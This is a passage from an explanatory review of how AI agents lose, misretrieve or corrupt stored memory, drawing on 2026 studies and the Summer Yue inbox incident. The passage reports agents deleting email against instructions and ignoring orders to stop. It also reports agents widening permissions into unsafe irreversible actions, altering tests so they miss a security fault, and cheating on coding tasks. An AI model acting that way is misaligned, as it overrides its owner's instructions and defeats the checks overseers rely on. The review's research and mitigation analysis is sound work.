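In another 100 tasks, the agent could run a safety check itself, without involving anyone else. Notes made agents less likely to run these checks too. Across both sets of tasks, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, even though the agents had standing instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

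For most of these models, the note did more damage than the transcript. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But the transcripts, which recorded the user's exact words, also made most of the models less careful, so part of the error happens when the agent applies a permission to a new situation. The wording of a note is also a poor guide to its effect. Notes rated relatively narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so an operator who finds nothing alarming in an agent's notes can't conclude that they are safe.

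The same thing happened with working methods. Liang and colleagues had agents repair ten outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right fix. They then gave the agents correct tests that had caught a real security fault. In 82% of runs with notes from the earlier repairs, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. It did this in 3% of runs without notes and under 1% with transcripts, so nearly all the harm came from the agent's own rewriting of what it had learned.

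Fable 5 did much better than the older models in both experiments, but improvement was not steady across models. On coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely changed Sonnet 4.6's. Liang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to expose this failure and loaded the relevant note every time, so their rates do not show how often the failure happens in real use.

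### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew nearly 10 million views. People often cite the case as an example of compaction erasing a safety rule.

The screenshots show part of what happened. Willison (2026) describes the agent running commands to bulk-delete email, including one to remove everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She eventually stopped it by killing the processes on the computer where it ran.

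Yue says she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. By her account, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the lost instruction as something Yue reported. The screenshots show the agent's commands but not the summary it was working from, so they cannot confirm that the instruction was missing.

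Yue's explanation is plausible given Chen's results, but other causes could have contributed. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to look at this inbox. It may have extended that permission to the new inbox, much as Liang and colleagues' agents did.

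When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This answer does not disprove her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule and the agent could have replied the same way even if the rule had been lost. But losing the instruction would not explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop. The harness may not have passed those messages to the model until its current run of commands had finished.

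### Putting the rule back

Yue's agent told her that it had now written the rule into MEMORY.md, its file of lasting notes. The rule will be back in the agent's context after every compaction if the harness reloads the file each time. But if the agent reads the file once and the text becomes part of the history, the next compaction can remove it again.

Chen tested a more dependable method called constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a protected block, leaves that block out of compaction and inserts it word for word into the new context. It also checks that the rule is still present. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents did not become overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as purchases below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule sat in the full history.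 Pinning still worked when Chen added 15 unrelated rules to the block.

The method needs a rule that the harness can identify and quote, such as "Ask the owner before spending over $500." A preference that the owner never stated outright would be harder to pin, such as a reluctance to haggle with Alder that shows only in the tone of several emails. The block also has to change when the owner's wishes do. If the owner raises the limit to $800 in week three and the harness keeps inserting the old figure, the pinned rule becomes a false entry that compaction can never remove.

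Pinning also leaves the problem of growing permissions. Suppose the owner approves a $520 order in the second week and adds, "just do it, no need to ask". The agent records that the owner does not want to be asked about orders. In week five, a $6,000 order is waiting, and the agent sees both the pinned $500 rule and its own note. Chen did not test pinned rules against a mistaken note written by the agent, so it is unclear which the agent would follow.

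The owner could avoid relying on the record by setting the shop's bank account to refuse payments above $500 without approval. That limit would hold whatever the summary contained, although the agent could still split an $800 order into two payments of $400.

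## When does an agent miss or misuse what it has stored?

An agent can still miss a warning that survives compaction in a notes file. The harness can load a short file into the context window every time, but a store that grows for weeks gets too long for that, so many systems search the store and load only the entries that seem relevant.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval depends first on how the system writes its entries. A model condenses a conversation or a day's work into short statements, such as "Birch sells boxes at $0.40 each". According to *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), the memory library Mem0 paraphrases when it writes these statements, so an entry may not share the wording of the original. An embedding model then converts each entry into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

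Later, the agent writes a query, or the harness uses the latest message as one. The embedding model converts the query in the same way, and the software typically compares it with the entries by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q and m are the lists of numbers for the query and the stored entry. The score is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Some systems instead rank entries by the words they share with the query, often with BM25, a formula that gives rare words more weight.

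The software sorts the entries by similarity score and returns the top few, which the harness pastes into the prompt. The model never sees the rest. The systems tested in *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) returned between six and twelve entries. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes this order as a weakness because the software selects entries by score before the language model, the only component that knows enough about the world to judge their relevance, has seen any of them.

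### Finding the price and missing the warning

In week six, the shop's agent needs boxes. Birch sells boxes as well as mugs, and its price list from the first week is in the memory store. The agent searches for "packaging supplier" and the harness returns the three highest-scoring entries out of 300. The scores here are invented.

| Rank | Entry | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch, packaging supplier: boxes at $0.40 each | 0.71 |
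| 2 | Alder does not sell packaging | 0.64 |
| 3 | Customers like the plain brown boxes | 0.52 |
| 41 | Paid Birch for 60 mugs, nothing came, don't pay them again | 0.33 |

The agent sees last month's price and no warning, so it pays Birch again. The warning ranks 41st because it is about mugs and a lost payment, and it contains neither "packaging" nor "supplier". Searching for "Birch" before paying would probably have found it, but the three returned entries give the agent no reason to search again.

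*MemFail* (2026) records a case in which a search missed the stored entry that the model needed. The system had received the fact that a woman named Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. It was then asked whether she would write from a distant resort. The search returned an entry saying that she writes during "certain visits to places", but not the one that named her hometown, and the model answered "maybe".

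Returning more entries helps only if the missing one ranks just below the cutoff. *Causal Memory Policy* describes a replay of long chat histories in which Mem0 failed to retrieve 18 required entries. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, so a somewhat longer list would have missed most of them. Their similarity scores also varied so widely that no simple threshold would have separated them from irrelevant entries.

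### When the agent does not know to look

An agent can miss a stored fact when the request gives no hint that the fact matters. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the allergy note nor the request mentions almonds.

The researchers built 125 tasks like this one. They put each personal fact in the middle of a long chat history and added 38 more sessions before the test. They then asked a direct question ("what am I allergic to?") and an indirect one (the macaron request). The best of six memory systems answered 100% of the direct questions correctly, but none used the fact in more than 14.4% of the indirect ones. When the researchers placed the fact in the prompt themselves, the same model, GPT-5-mini, used it 84.0% of the time. The model knew that macarons contain almond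 flour, and the system had stored the allergy, but the search rarely retrieved the allergy in response to the indirect request.

A larger embedding model helped a little, and with it a system called A-Mem answered every direct question but retrieved the fact for 12.0% of the indirect ones. An agent that could take fifteen search steps did no better than the others. Always keeping a short profile of the user in the prompt raised success to 68.8%.

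These rates describe only a hard class of request, because Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks for having an obvious match between fact and request. The rates don't show how often such hard requests come up. The results on direct questions show why an owner might trust an agent too much. If the shop's owner asks, "What's my spending rule?", the agent can answer correctly and still miss the rule an hour later.

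An agent searching its memory can miss a spending rule because the request it applies to is worded differently. "Restock the blue mugs before the fair" bears little resemblance to "ask the owner before spending over $500", even if the order will cost $620. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes a test called TriggerBench, in which a condition appears early in a conversation and a later message makes it relevant, usually in different words. A standard retrieval system scored 51.62%. The paper also cites evidence that systems which select memories for their usefulness tend to forget conditions of this kind. Pinning the rule in the prompt avoids the search. A second agent can also remind the first, as a later section discusses.

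### Old entries beside their corrections

Suppose Alder raises its price from $4.20 to $4.90 a mug in week four and the agent saves a new entry without deleting the old one. Both entries closely match the query "Alder price per mug". *All-Mem* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user says they have tried three Korean restaurants and later corrects the number to four.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) measured how often outdated values appear in an agent's prompts. When a store kept every version of a fact, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value, usually alongside the current one. When the software filed each fact under a key, such as "Alder, price per mug", and retired the old value as soon as a new one arrived, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value. The test deliberately revised 80% of its facts, far more than most stores would see. Reweighting the results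 for a store where 70% of facts never change narrowed the gap, but the keyed store still retrieved a clean set of facts 87.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the store that kept every version.

A model that sees both the old and current versions of a fact often picks the old one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 74 questions about facts that had changed. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the old value.

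Raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on a set of 100 questions from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was present every time.

The choice of facts may explain part of this effect. The benchmark invents its corrections, such as a claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the old value often matches what the model learned in training. With a mug's price, the model has no learned value that conflicts with the correction. The models were also small, and models vary widely in how often they give the old value. In a separate test of revised facts with keyword retrieval in *TASK Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the old value 53.3% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 14.0%.

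*When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting by date, an obvious remedy, can push relevant entries down the list, and that a model told to prefer recent entries can still choose wrongly. Retiring old entries can also remove facts that are still true. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced it with a cold when the user caught one. In the shop, a system that files "Birch never delivered" under "Birch, latest news" could lose the warning as soon as Birch sends a friendly email.

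### Can memory be worse than no memory?

An agent with outdated memories may do worse than one with no memory. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) writes that once facts changed, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A memory company sponsored that issue of his newsletter, but he also gives an example of his own. Two weeks after he gave his agent a memory, it told him that a vendor approval was pending when he had cleared it a week earlier.

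Bronsdon correctly reports the numbers from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). However, the test used a fixed program, not a language model. The program worked through 160 tasks in four phases, using a record of what had worked before to help choose a tool for each task. In the reversal phase, the tool that used to work stopped working and a different one became correct.

| Success during the reversal | Append-only | Newest entry replaces old | No memory | Contradicted entries retired |
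|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21.0% | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Real files and tools | 20.3% | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |

Replacing old entries with new ones didn't help here because the program saved only successes. While it followed the outdated record, it kept failing, so it rarely had a new success to save. The next section explains how false entries persist in this way.

A program that follows outdated instructions will do worse than one with no instructions, so the test is little evidence of how often a language model would follow them. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about revised facts. It scored 58.3% with append-only memory and 89.0% with memory that either replaced or retired old entries. That test has no result for a model without memory, so it can't show that memory did more harm than good. On questions that required combining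 several facts, the model scored 4% when old entries were retired and 8% with append-only memory. With a history of about 262,000 tokens, the scores were 0% and 35%, respectively. Those tests used at most 100 questions each, but they suggest that retiring entries isn't a general solution.

The more useful contribution is a condition for when memory hurts. Let ξ be the chance that a search returns an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than none when

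ξ × η > b

Suppose the shop's search returns an outdated price in 70% of purchases and the agent follows it half the time. Outdated entries then spoil 35% of purchases, so memory is worth having only if its correct entries save more than that. If the agent follows outdated prices only 12% of the time, roughly as Qwen3-14B did, they spoil about 8% of purchases. A better model can therefore make the same memory useful, even with its outdated entries.

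### Acting on a wrong note

An agent that acts on a wrong note may move further from the right course with each step. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested this on 231 browser tasks with a median length of 15 steps. Each task had a correct path and a plausible wrong one. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted one helpful and one misleading note for each task, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The agent then saw one of the notes at every step.

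| Model | Success with no note | Change with helpful note | Change with misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | +29.9 points | −10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 points | −21.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 points | −26.0 points |

Misleading notes reduced the success rate to about 1% for three of the models and about 7% for Gemini. The stronger models lost more because they started with higher success rates. A note about an unrelated task on the same site changed success by less than three percentage points, so the misleading content caused the harm, not the extra text.

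On 77 tasks from another set, WebArena, agents followed the misleading note on their first action 63% to 72% of the time, as judged by a model, with little difference between weak and strong models. Among runs of the two Qwen models that a misleading note had diverted, 7% to 15% returned to the path the agent took without a note, compared with 27% to 42% after a helpful note. The researchers picked these 77 tasks because notes changed their outcomes, so the rates are probably higher than on ordinary tasks.

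Here a language model did worse with memory than without it, which the reversal test could not establish. But Chen, Bai and Yuille put the notes directly into the agent's context, with no search involved, so the experiment measures only the harm after a bad note arrives. When they let two models retrieve notes from earlier runs on the full set of 684 WebArena tasks, success changed by only −2.3 to +1.7 points.

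Warning Qwen3.5-27B to verify notes before acting reduced the damage from misleading notes by 17.2 points, but it also removed 11.0 points of the gain from helpful ones. Trying each task without notes first and adding the helpful note only after a failure did slightly better than always showing the note. This works when a task can be repeated and the agent learns that it failed, but the shop's agent can't take back a payment to Birch.

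### Can the agent find its own bad entries?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could trace a wrong answer back to the stored entry that caused it. Their *MemDoctor* experiments cover multimodal dialogue memory, in which a model stores conversations containing text and photos and later answers questions about them, but doesn't take actions in the world.

The researchers planted one error at a time in a memory system running Qwen3-VL-30B and let the conversation continue to its end. The errors included omissions, distortions (plausible wrong values), and update losses, in which a fact drops out when the system merges two entries. To cause a retrieval miss, they left the store unchanged and pushed the right entry below the search cutoff. For most errors, they also ran a control in which they rearranged or lightly reworded the same entries without changing any facts.

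| Planted error | Cases | Still stored at the end | Quoted in wrong answers | Wrong answers after error | Wrong answers in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 130 | 65% | 62% | 28% | 3% |
| Distortion | 133 | 80% | 97% | 45% | 2% |
| Update loss | 11 | 73% | 80% | 45% | 0% |
| Retrieval miss | 289 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 45% | No control |

Distortions were the most durable of the common errors. When a wrong answer followed a distortion, the model nearly always cited the altered entry as its evidence, so the answer looked well supported. Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 points when no other entry or image held the fact, and by 10 points when one did. The shop's warning about Birch has no such backup because it is in a single note.

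To find an error, the model works backward. It checks whether the retrieved entries support the answer, then searches lower-ranked entries, then looks at earlier versions of each entry. If it still can't find the fact, it rewrites the entry from the original conversation. Jiang and colleagues tested this method on 247 failures caused by planted errors and told the model whenever its answer was wrong. Within five attempts, it identified the stage where the error occurred in 67% of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62%. It recovered the most answers after retrieval misses (69%). For omissions, it recovered only 30%, although it located 68% of the errors.

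Without that feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the distortions. An answer based on a distorted entry agrees with that entry, so comparing the two reveals no problem. When the researchers ran the method with a smaller model on 1,711 ordinary questions, again without feedback, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.6%.

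The shop's agent would get some feedback of the kind that helped, but only a week after paying for Birch's boxes, when it learns that they haven't come. It could then trace the mistake only if the harness had kept the original emails. *MemDoctor* also discarded each repair before the next question, so the results don't show whether repairs would accumulate over weeks.

### Tests across many sessions

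Memory systems now do well on older tests that ask questions about past chats. *LycheeMemory V2* reports 89.22% on LoCoMo and 92.20% on LongMemEval-S, two of the best-known such tests. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the LongMemEval histories are about 115,000 tokens long, which would fit in current models' context windows, and both tests score answers, not actions.

Agents score lower when they have to use what they remember than when they only have to recall it. *DolphinBench* (2026) simulates years of conversation between a user and an agent, then sets tasks that require details from that history. The best agent completed 70.67% of them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) found that agents consistently scored higher on recalling individual memories than on completing a whole session's work.

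MemoryArena is harder still because its tasks depend on each other. For example, a shopping chain has six purchases, and the early ones affect what the agent should buy later. *Leto* (2026), a memory system, has the best results in its developers' own comparison, completing 18.33% of chains and making 32.01% of the possible progress, averaged over shopping, travel, search, maths and physics. Every other system in the comparison did at least as much harm as good in at least one of those areas.

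Memory problems don't explain all of the low score, since an agent with a perfect record can still fail a physics problem. The gain over an agent with no memory is a better measure of how much memory helped, and it grew along the chain but stayed modest. In shopping, *Leto* added 1.3 points at the first purchase and 7.3 at the sixth. In search, it added nothing at the first question and about 14 points at the eighth.

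None of these benchmarks covers weeks of real time. *LongMemEval-V2* has the longest histories, from 25 million to 115 million tokens, but they are recordings of earlier web sessions, and its 451 questions come afterwards. *DolphinBench* also supplies a finished history. An agent reading a finished history can't damage it by acting on a bad note one week and recording the consequences the next. In *MemoryArena*, the agent's earlier choices affect its later tasks, but only over a handful of steps, and no outside changes, such as a supplier raising its prices, happen while the agent is away.

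## How does a false entry keep itself alive?

An agent that acts on its notes also produces much of the evidence for its next notes. A wrong note can therefore persist after the mistake that caused it, even if every summary is accurate and every search finds the relevant entry.

### One conclusion and no second look

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls an outside service, API X, and gets no reply in time. The service may have shut down, or it may be refusing requests for a few minutes because it has received too many. Most memory systems store a single conclusion, so the agent writes "API X failed" and drops the possibility that the problem is temporary. In later sessions it reads the note and does the work another way, so it never sees a call to API X succeed. A system that turns experience into advice may add "avoid API X", and the log of later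 sessions will seem to support that advice. Even if the agent corrects the entry after one successful call, the next timeout changes it back.

A false note gains support only if it changes what the agent does. If the shop's agent wrongly records that Alder's office is in Leeds, the note may survive for weeks, but the agent orders mugs as before, and this produces no new evidence for the note. The false note that Alder has closed does change the agent's orders, so each week's log shows the shop managing without Alder, which seems to confirm the note.

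Liao and colleagues propose storing rival conclusions side by side, each with a probability. When an observation supports a conclusion, its probability p rises to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the strength of the evidence. With p at 0.5 and Δ at 0.4, the new value is 0.7. The probability never exceeds 0.99, and it drops to 0.25 when an observation supports a rival. The agent therefore still sees a reason to try API X again. The method had the best average score among the systems compared on a test of chat memory and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

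The formula treats every observation as new evidence, which could be a weakness. If the shop's agent mistook five notes copied from one unanswered email for five separate observations of strength 0.4, its confidence that Alder had closed would rise from 50% to 96%.

An early public case came from a 2025 livestream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played an old Pokémon game, using a harness built by an independent developer. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 uses the term "context poisoning" for episodes in which false information about the game entered the agent's goals and summary. The agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals, and the false information often took a very long time to clear. In a related episode, the agent spent many hours trying to find tea for a guard. The tea exists in a later remake of the game but not in the version it was playing. These are observations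 of livestreamed play, not a controlled test.

### Copying past mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of three agents that store past tasks with the answers they gave, and look up the most similar ones as examples for each new task. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. All three used GPT-4o-mini in most experiments and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

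The researchers varied which finished tasks went into the store. The fixed store kept only its first 100 to 180 examples. The others added either every task, only those a model judged to be good, or only those confirmed by comparison with the correct answer.

| Success rate | Fixed store | Every task added | Added if a model approved | Added if confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
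| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to give an answer close to the stored answer, so they repeated errors as readily as successes.

Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of the errors by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but with each stored answer replaced by the correct one. The agent that learned from its own answers fell behind this version from the start. The gap kept widening when the agent stored every task, or every task that a model approved, but closed after about 2,000 tasks when it stored only confirmed answers.

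Removing bad examples depended on the same kind of judgement. Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results raised success by 0.9 to 4.3 points when the correct answers determined which results were poor. When a model decided instead, success at detecting network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model sometimes deleted useful examples.

The tasks were separate, so no agent could avoid a test that would have refuted its mistake. The experiment shows false entries spreading by imitation, which is only part of the loop in the API X example.

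### Drawing the wrong lesson from failure

In a design called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines published logs of GPT-3.5-turbo using Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld chores. The agent wrote at least one explanation for 50 of the chores. For 16 of those 50, at least half of the later explanations were near copies of earlier ones.

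The agent wrote 121 explanations for those 16 chores, and none named the object it was supposed to handle. One chore was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 explanations for it were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulator had stated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

Chores with repeated explanations took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. Hard chores could account for both the repetition and the slow progress, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 chores and erased the explanations before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on its first try, which had taken seven and eight attempts with the explanations. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten attempts allowed.

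The paper concludes that memory did harm in two chores and that the rest were too hard. Its own table casts doubt on this, because it lists 12 of the 16 chores as solved in nine attempts or fewer in the original logs, although the text says that the agent with memory solved none within ten. If the table is right, either the agent did worse on ten chores without its explanations, or the rerun differed from the original logs in some other way.

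The specific error also seems limited to an old model. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its explanations, though it too solved only two of the 16 chores. Dixit and colleagues also had software copy the failed actions from the log into the prompt, so that GPT-3.5-turbo didn't have to infer where it went wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo then named the right object 86% of the time and solved three chores.

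More informative feedback may make repetition less likely. In programming problems, where a failed test shows the exact error, the agent got stuck repeating itself on 17% of the problems that needed an explanation. The figure was 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in a simulated online store, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. The tasks also differed in kind, so feedback may not fully explain the gap.

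Newer models also store lessons that justify their mistakes. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose rules forbid paying for a changed booking with a travel certificate. The system refuses the payment, and the agent stores advice to reorder the steps and try the certificate again.

Zhu and colleagues took retail tasks on which at least one run had failed, and three people compared the stored lessons with the records of the runs. When the agent, running on MiniMax-M2.1, wrote lessons from its own single run, 22% of them endorsed an error. The rate was 5% when a different model compared four runs by two other models and both of those models had to approve each lesson. On a fixed set of proposed lessons, this review caught 88% of the wrong ones but also rejected 18% of the correct ones. In selected cases where the agent had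 retrieved a wrong lesson, the researchers removed or corrected it, and the agent repeated the error less often, so the stored lesson was at least part of the cause.

### Rules that come back after deletion

Deleting a false entry may not be enough if the log still shows what the agent did because of it. Suppose the shop's owner deletes the note that Alder has closed. The order history still shows five weeks of purchases from a more expensive supplier, so the next time the agent draws lessons from its history, it may conclude again that Alder is unavailable.

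*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and proposes a remedy named Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps records of its past runs and whether each succeeded. For a new task, it either reads similar past runs directly or has a model write guidance from them, and it discards the guidance when the task ends. A simple learning rule picks the approach that has worked best on similar tasks.

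They compared this with agents that kept past runs, rules drawn from those runs, or both. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted a separate set of test tasks with its memory frozen. The tests used three open-weight models on ALFWorld, online shopping and simple science experiments, for nine combinations of model and task.

| What the agent kept | Average success on test tasks |
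|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Past runs and rules | 49.3% |
| Past runs, with guidance written afresh and discarded | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, rules did better than no memory in all nine combinations. They did worse than past runs in seven.

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine comparisons. Both losses were with Google's Gemma-4-31B. In ALFWorld, Reflexion scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence 97.3%. In the science tasks, keeping both runs and rules scored 56.3% and Anti-Persistence 54.1%. Both gaps are within the variation between repeated runs.

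A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept the guidance it had written. Keeping it lowered success in all four combinations tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld had the largest drop, from 54.7% to 26.7%. Screening rules before storage gave mixed results. Success at online shopping rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 vetted new rules for an agent that stored only rules, but fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when a fixed set of vetted rules was added to Anti-Persistence.

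These results show that stored rules can hurt, but not that errors produce new errors. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues traced each rule's ancestry. They flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate was at least five points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they logged, new rules written from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged rule were flagged more often than others, by up to 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old rule and its descendants look harmful. Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules were in each group, and they call the result an association, not proof of cause.

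The remedy also leaves part of the loop in place, because the agent throws away its guidance but keeps the run that the guidance shaped, and may learn from that run later.

### How the false share moves

Where does the loop end if it keeps running? Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this with a simple store that only grows. At each step the agent retrieves some entries, answers a question from them and adds its answer as a new entry. Let f be the false share, the fraction of entries that are false. If g is the chance that the next entry is false and n is the number of entries, the expected change in f at each step is approximately

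(g − f) / n

Suppose a store has 100 entries and 30 are false, so f is 0.30. If the next entry has a 45% chance of being false, the false share rises by (0.45 − 0.30) / 100 on average, to 30.15%. If the chance is 20%, the share falls to 29.9%. At 20%, the agent still adds about one false entry every five steps, but it adds enough true ones to lower the false share. After 100 more entries, the false share would be 37.5% at a steady 45% chance and 25% at a steady 20%.

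In practice g changes, because it depends on what the agent reads. Chen and colleagues measured how often each model gave a false answer when anywhere from none to all eight of its retrieved entries were false. They call this relationship the copy function.

The copy function explains how a rare falsehood can spread. When a small share f of the entries is false, a random search for eight entries includes a false one with a probability of about 8f. If the agent copies a lone false entry with probability c, its next entry is false with a probability of about 8fc, which is greater than f when c is greater than 1/8. The falsehood therefore spreads, on average, if the agent sides with one false entry against seven true ones more than one time in eight. In tests using the capitals of real places, this threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

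### Why runs end mostly clean or mostly false

The main experiment used an invented company and financial figure, so no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten entries, nine of which gave the figure with one digit changed. The agent answered the same question 150 times, each time from eight entries chosen at random. Chen and colleagues ran five small and medium-sized models 44 times each.

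Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 ended mostly clean and eight finished in between. Two runs of Gemma-3-27B ended very differently even though the agent's first search returned seven false entries out of eight in both. In one, the agent answered correctly anyway and went on to write the true figure 148 times out of 150, leaving the store 6.9% false. In the other, it copied the false figure and never wrote the true one, leaving the store 99.4% false.

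The runs separate because the agent gives more false answers when it retrieves more false entries. Each false entry makes another false entry more likely, and each true entry makes one less likely. With the model replaced by a random draw that returned false 30% of the time whatever the store contained, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range.

The average false share across all runs therefore describes almost none of them. If agents' memories were 75% false on average, a typical agent would have either nearly all false notes or very few.

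How often the store ends mostly false depends on the model. Gemma's store ended mostly false in 68% of runs and Qwen3-8B's in all of them. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, also ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs. Starting with fewer false entries helped only partly, as Gemma's store still ended mostly false in half of 20 runs when only one of the ten starting entries was false.

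Luck in the first few answers matters too. In 12 of 15 early runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by the second step matched the final outcome. The equation, which gives the expected movement at each step, does not explain this. For four of the five models, it predicted that the false share would fall from its 90% start, yet most of their runs ended mostly false. Chen and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations for the early split, including the small size of the store.

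### Why early checks beat late ones

The researchers also gave the agent a fixed number of verified answers during the 150 steps, either at the start, spread evenly or at the end. The table shows the share of runs that ended mostly false, which was 47% with no verified answers.

| Verified answers | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
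| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five verified answers at the start cut bad outcomes from 47% of runs to 20%, while 45 at the end did not reduce them. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so the cut was from seven bad runs to three. The 47% baseline rose to 79% in the larger sample of 220 runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable. However, the three schedules kept the same order when the researchers repeated the 15-answer experiment with 220 runs per schedule.

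An early check works better than a late one partly because the store is still small. Adding 15 true entries to a store where nine of ten entries are false lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding the same 15 to a store where 144 of 145 are false lowers it only from 99% to 90%. The early check also comes before the agent has reread its own mistakes many times.

If the shop's agent visited Alder's website the day after the unanswered email, its record would hold one true note and one false one. By week five, every compaction has repeated the false note. A visit then would still give the agent the right answer that day, but the false notes would outnumber the new true one at the next search unless the harness retired them.

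### How a consistency check can protect the false majority

A filter that accepts only the majority answer can keep a false entry alive when most of the store is already false. Chen and colleagues tested such a filter on five models, starting each store with ten entries. When one entry was false, the filter helped or made no difference for every model. When nine were false, it admitted the falsehood and rejected each correction, so every model's store ended about 99.3% false.

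Suppose Alder emails a new price list in week five, when the shop's memory holds a dozen notes saying that Alder has closed. The agent writes a note that Alder is open, and the filter discards it as inconsistent with the others. The dozen notes look like broad agreement, but they all come from one source.

Zhu and colleagues' reviewers compared each lesson with the record of what had happened, not with lessons already in memory. This method could still fail if the reviewers shared the same misunderstanding.

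Labelling entries by their source did not reliably help either. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a label changed the outcome only when it was related to whether the entry was true. Knowing that the agent wrote an entry is little help in judging its accuracy if the agent is copying a store that is partly right and partly wrong. Chen and colleagues also ask whether the probabilities in *Belief Memory* would follow a growing false majority as simple counts do, but leave the question open.

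### How far the false-share results apply

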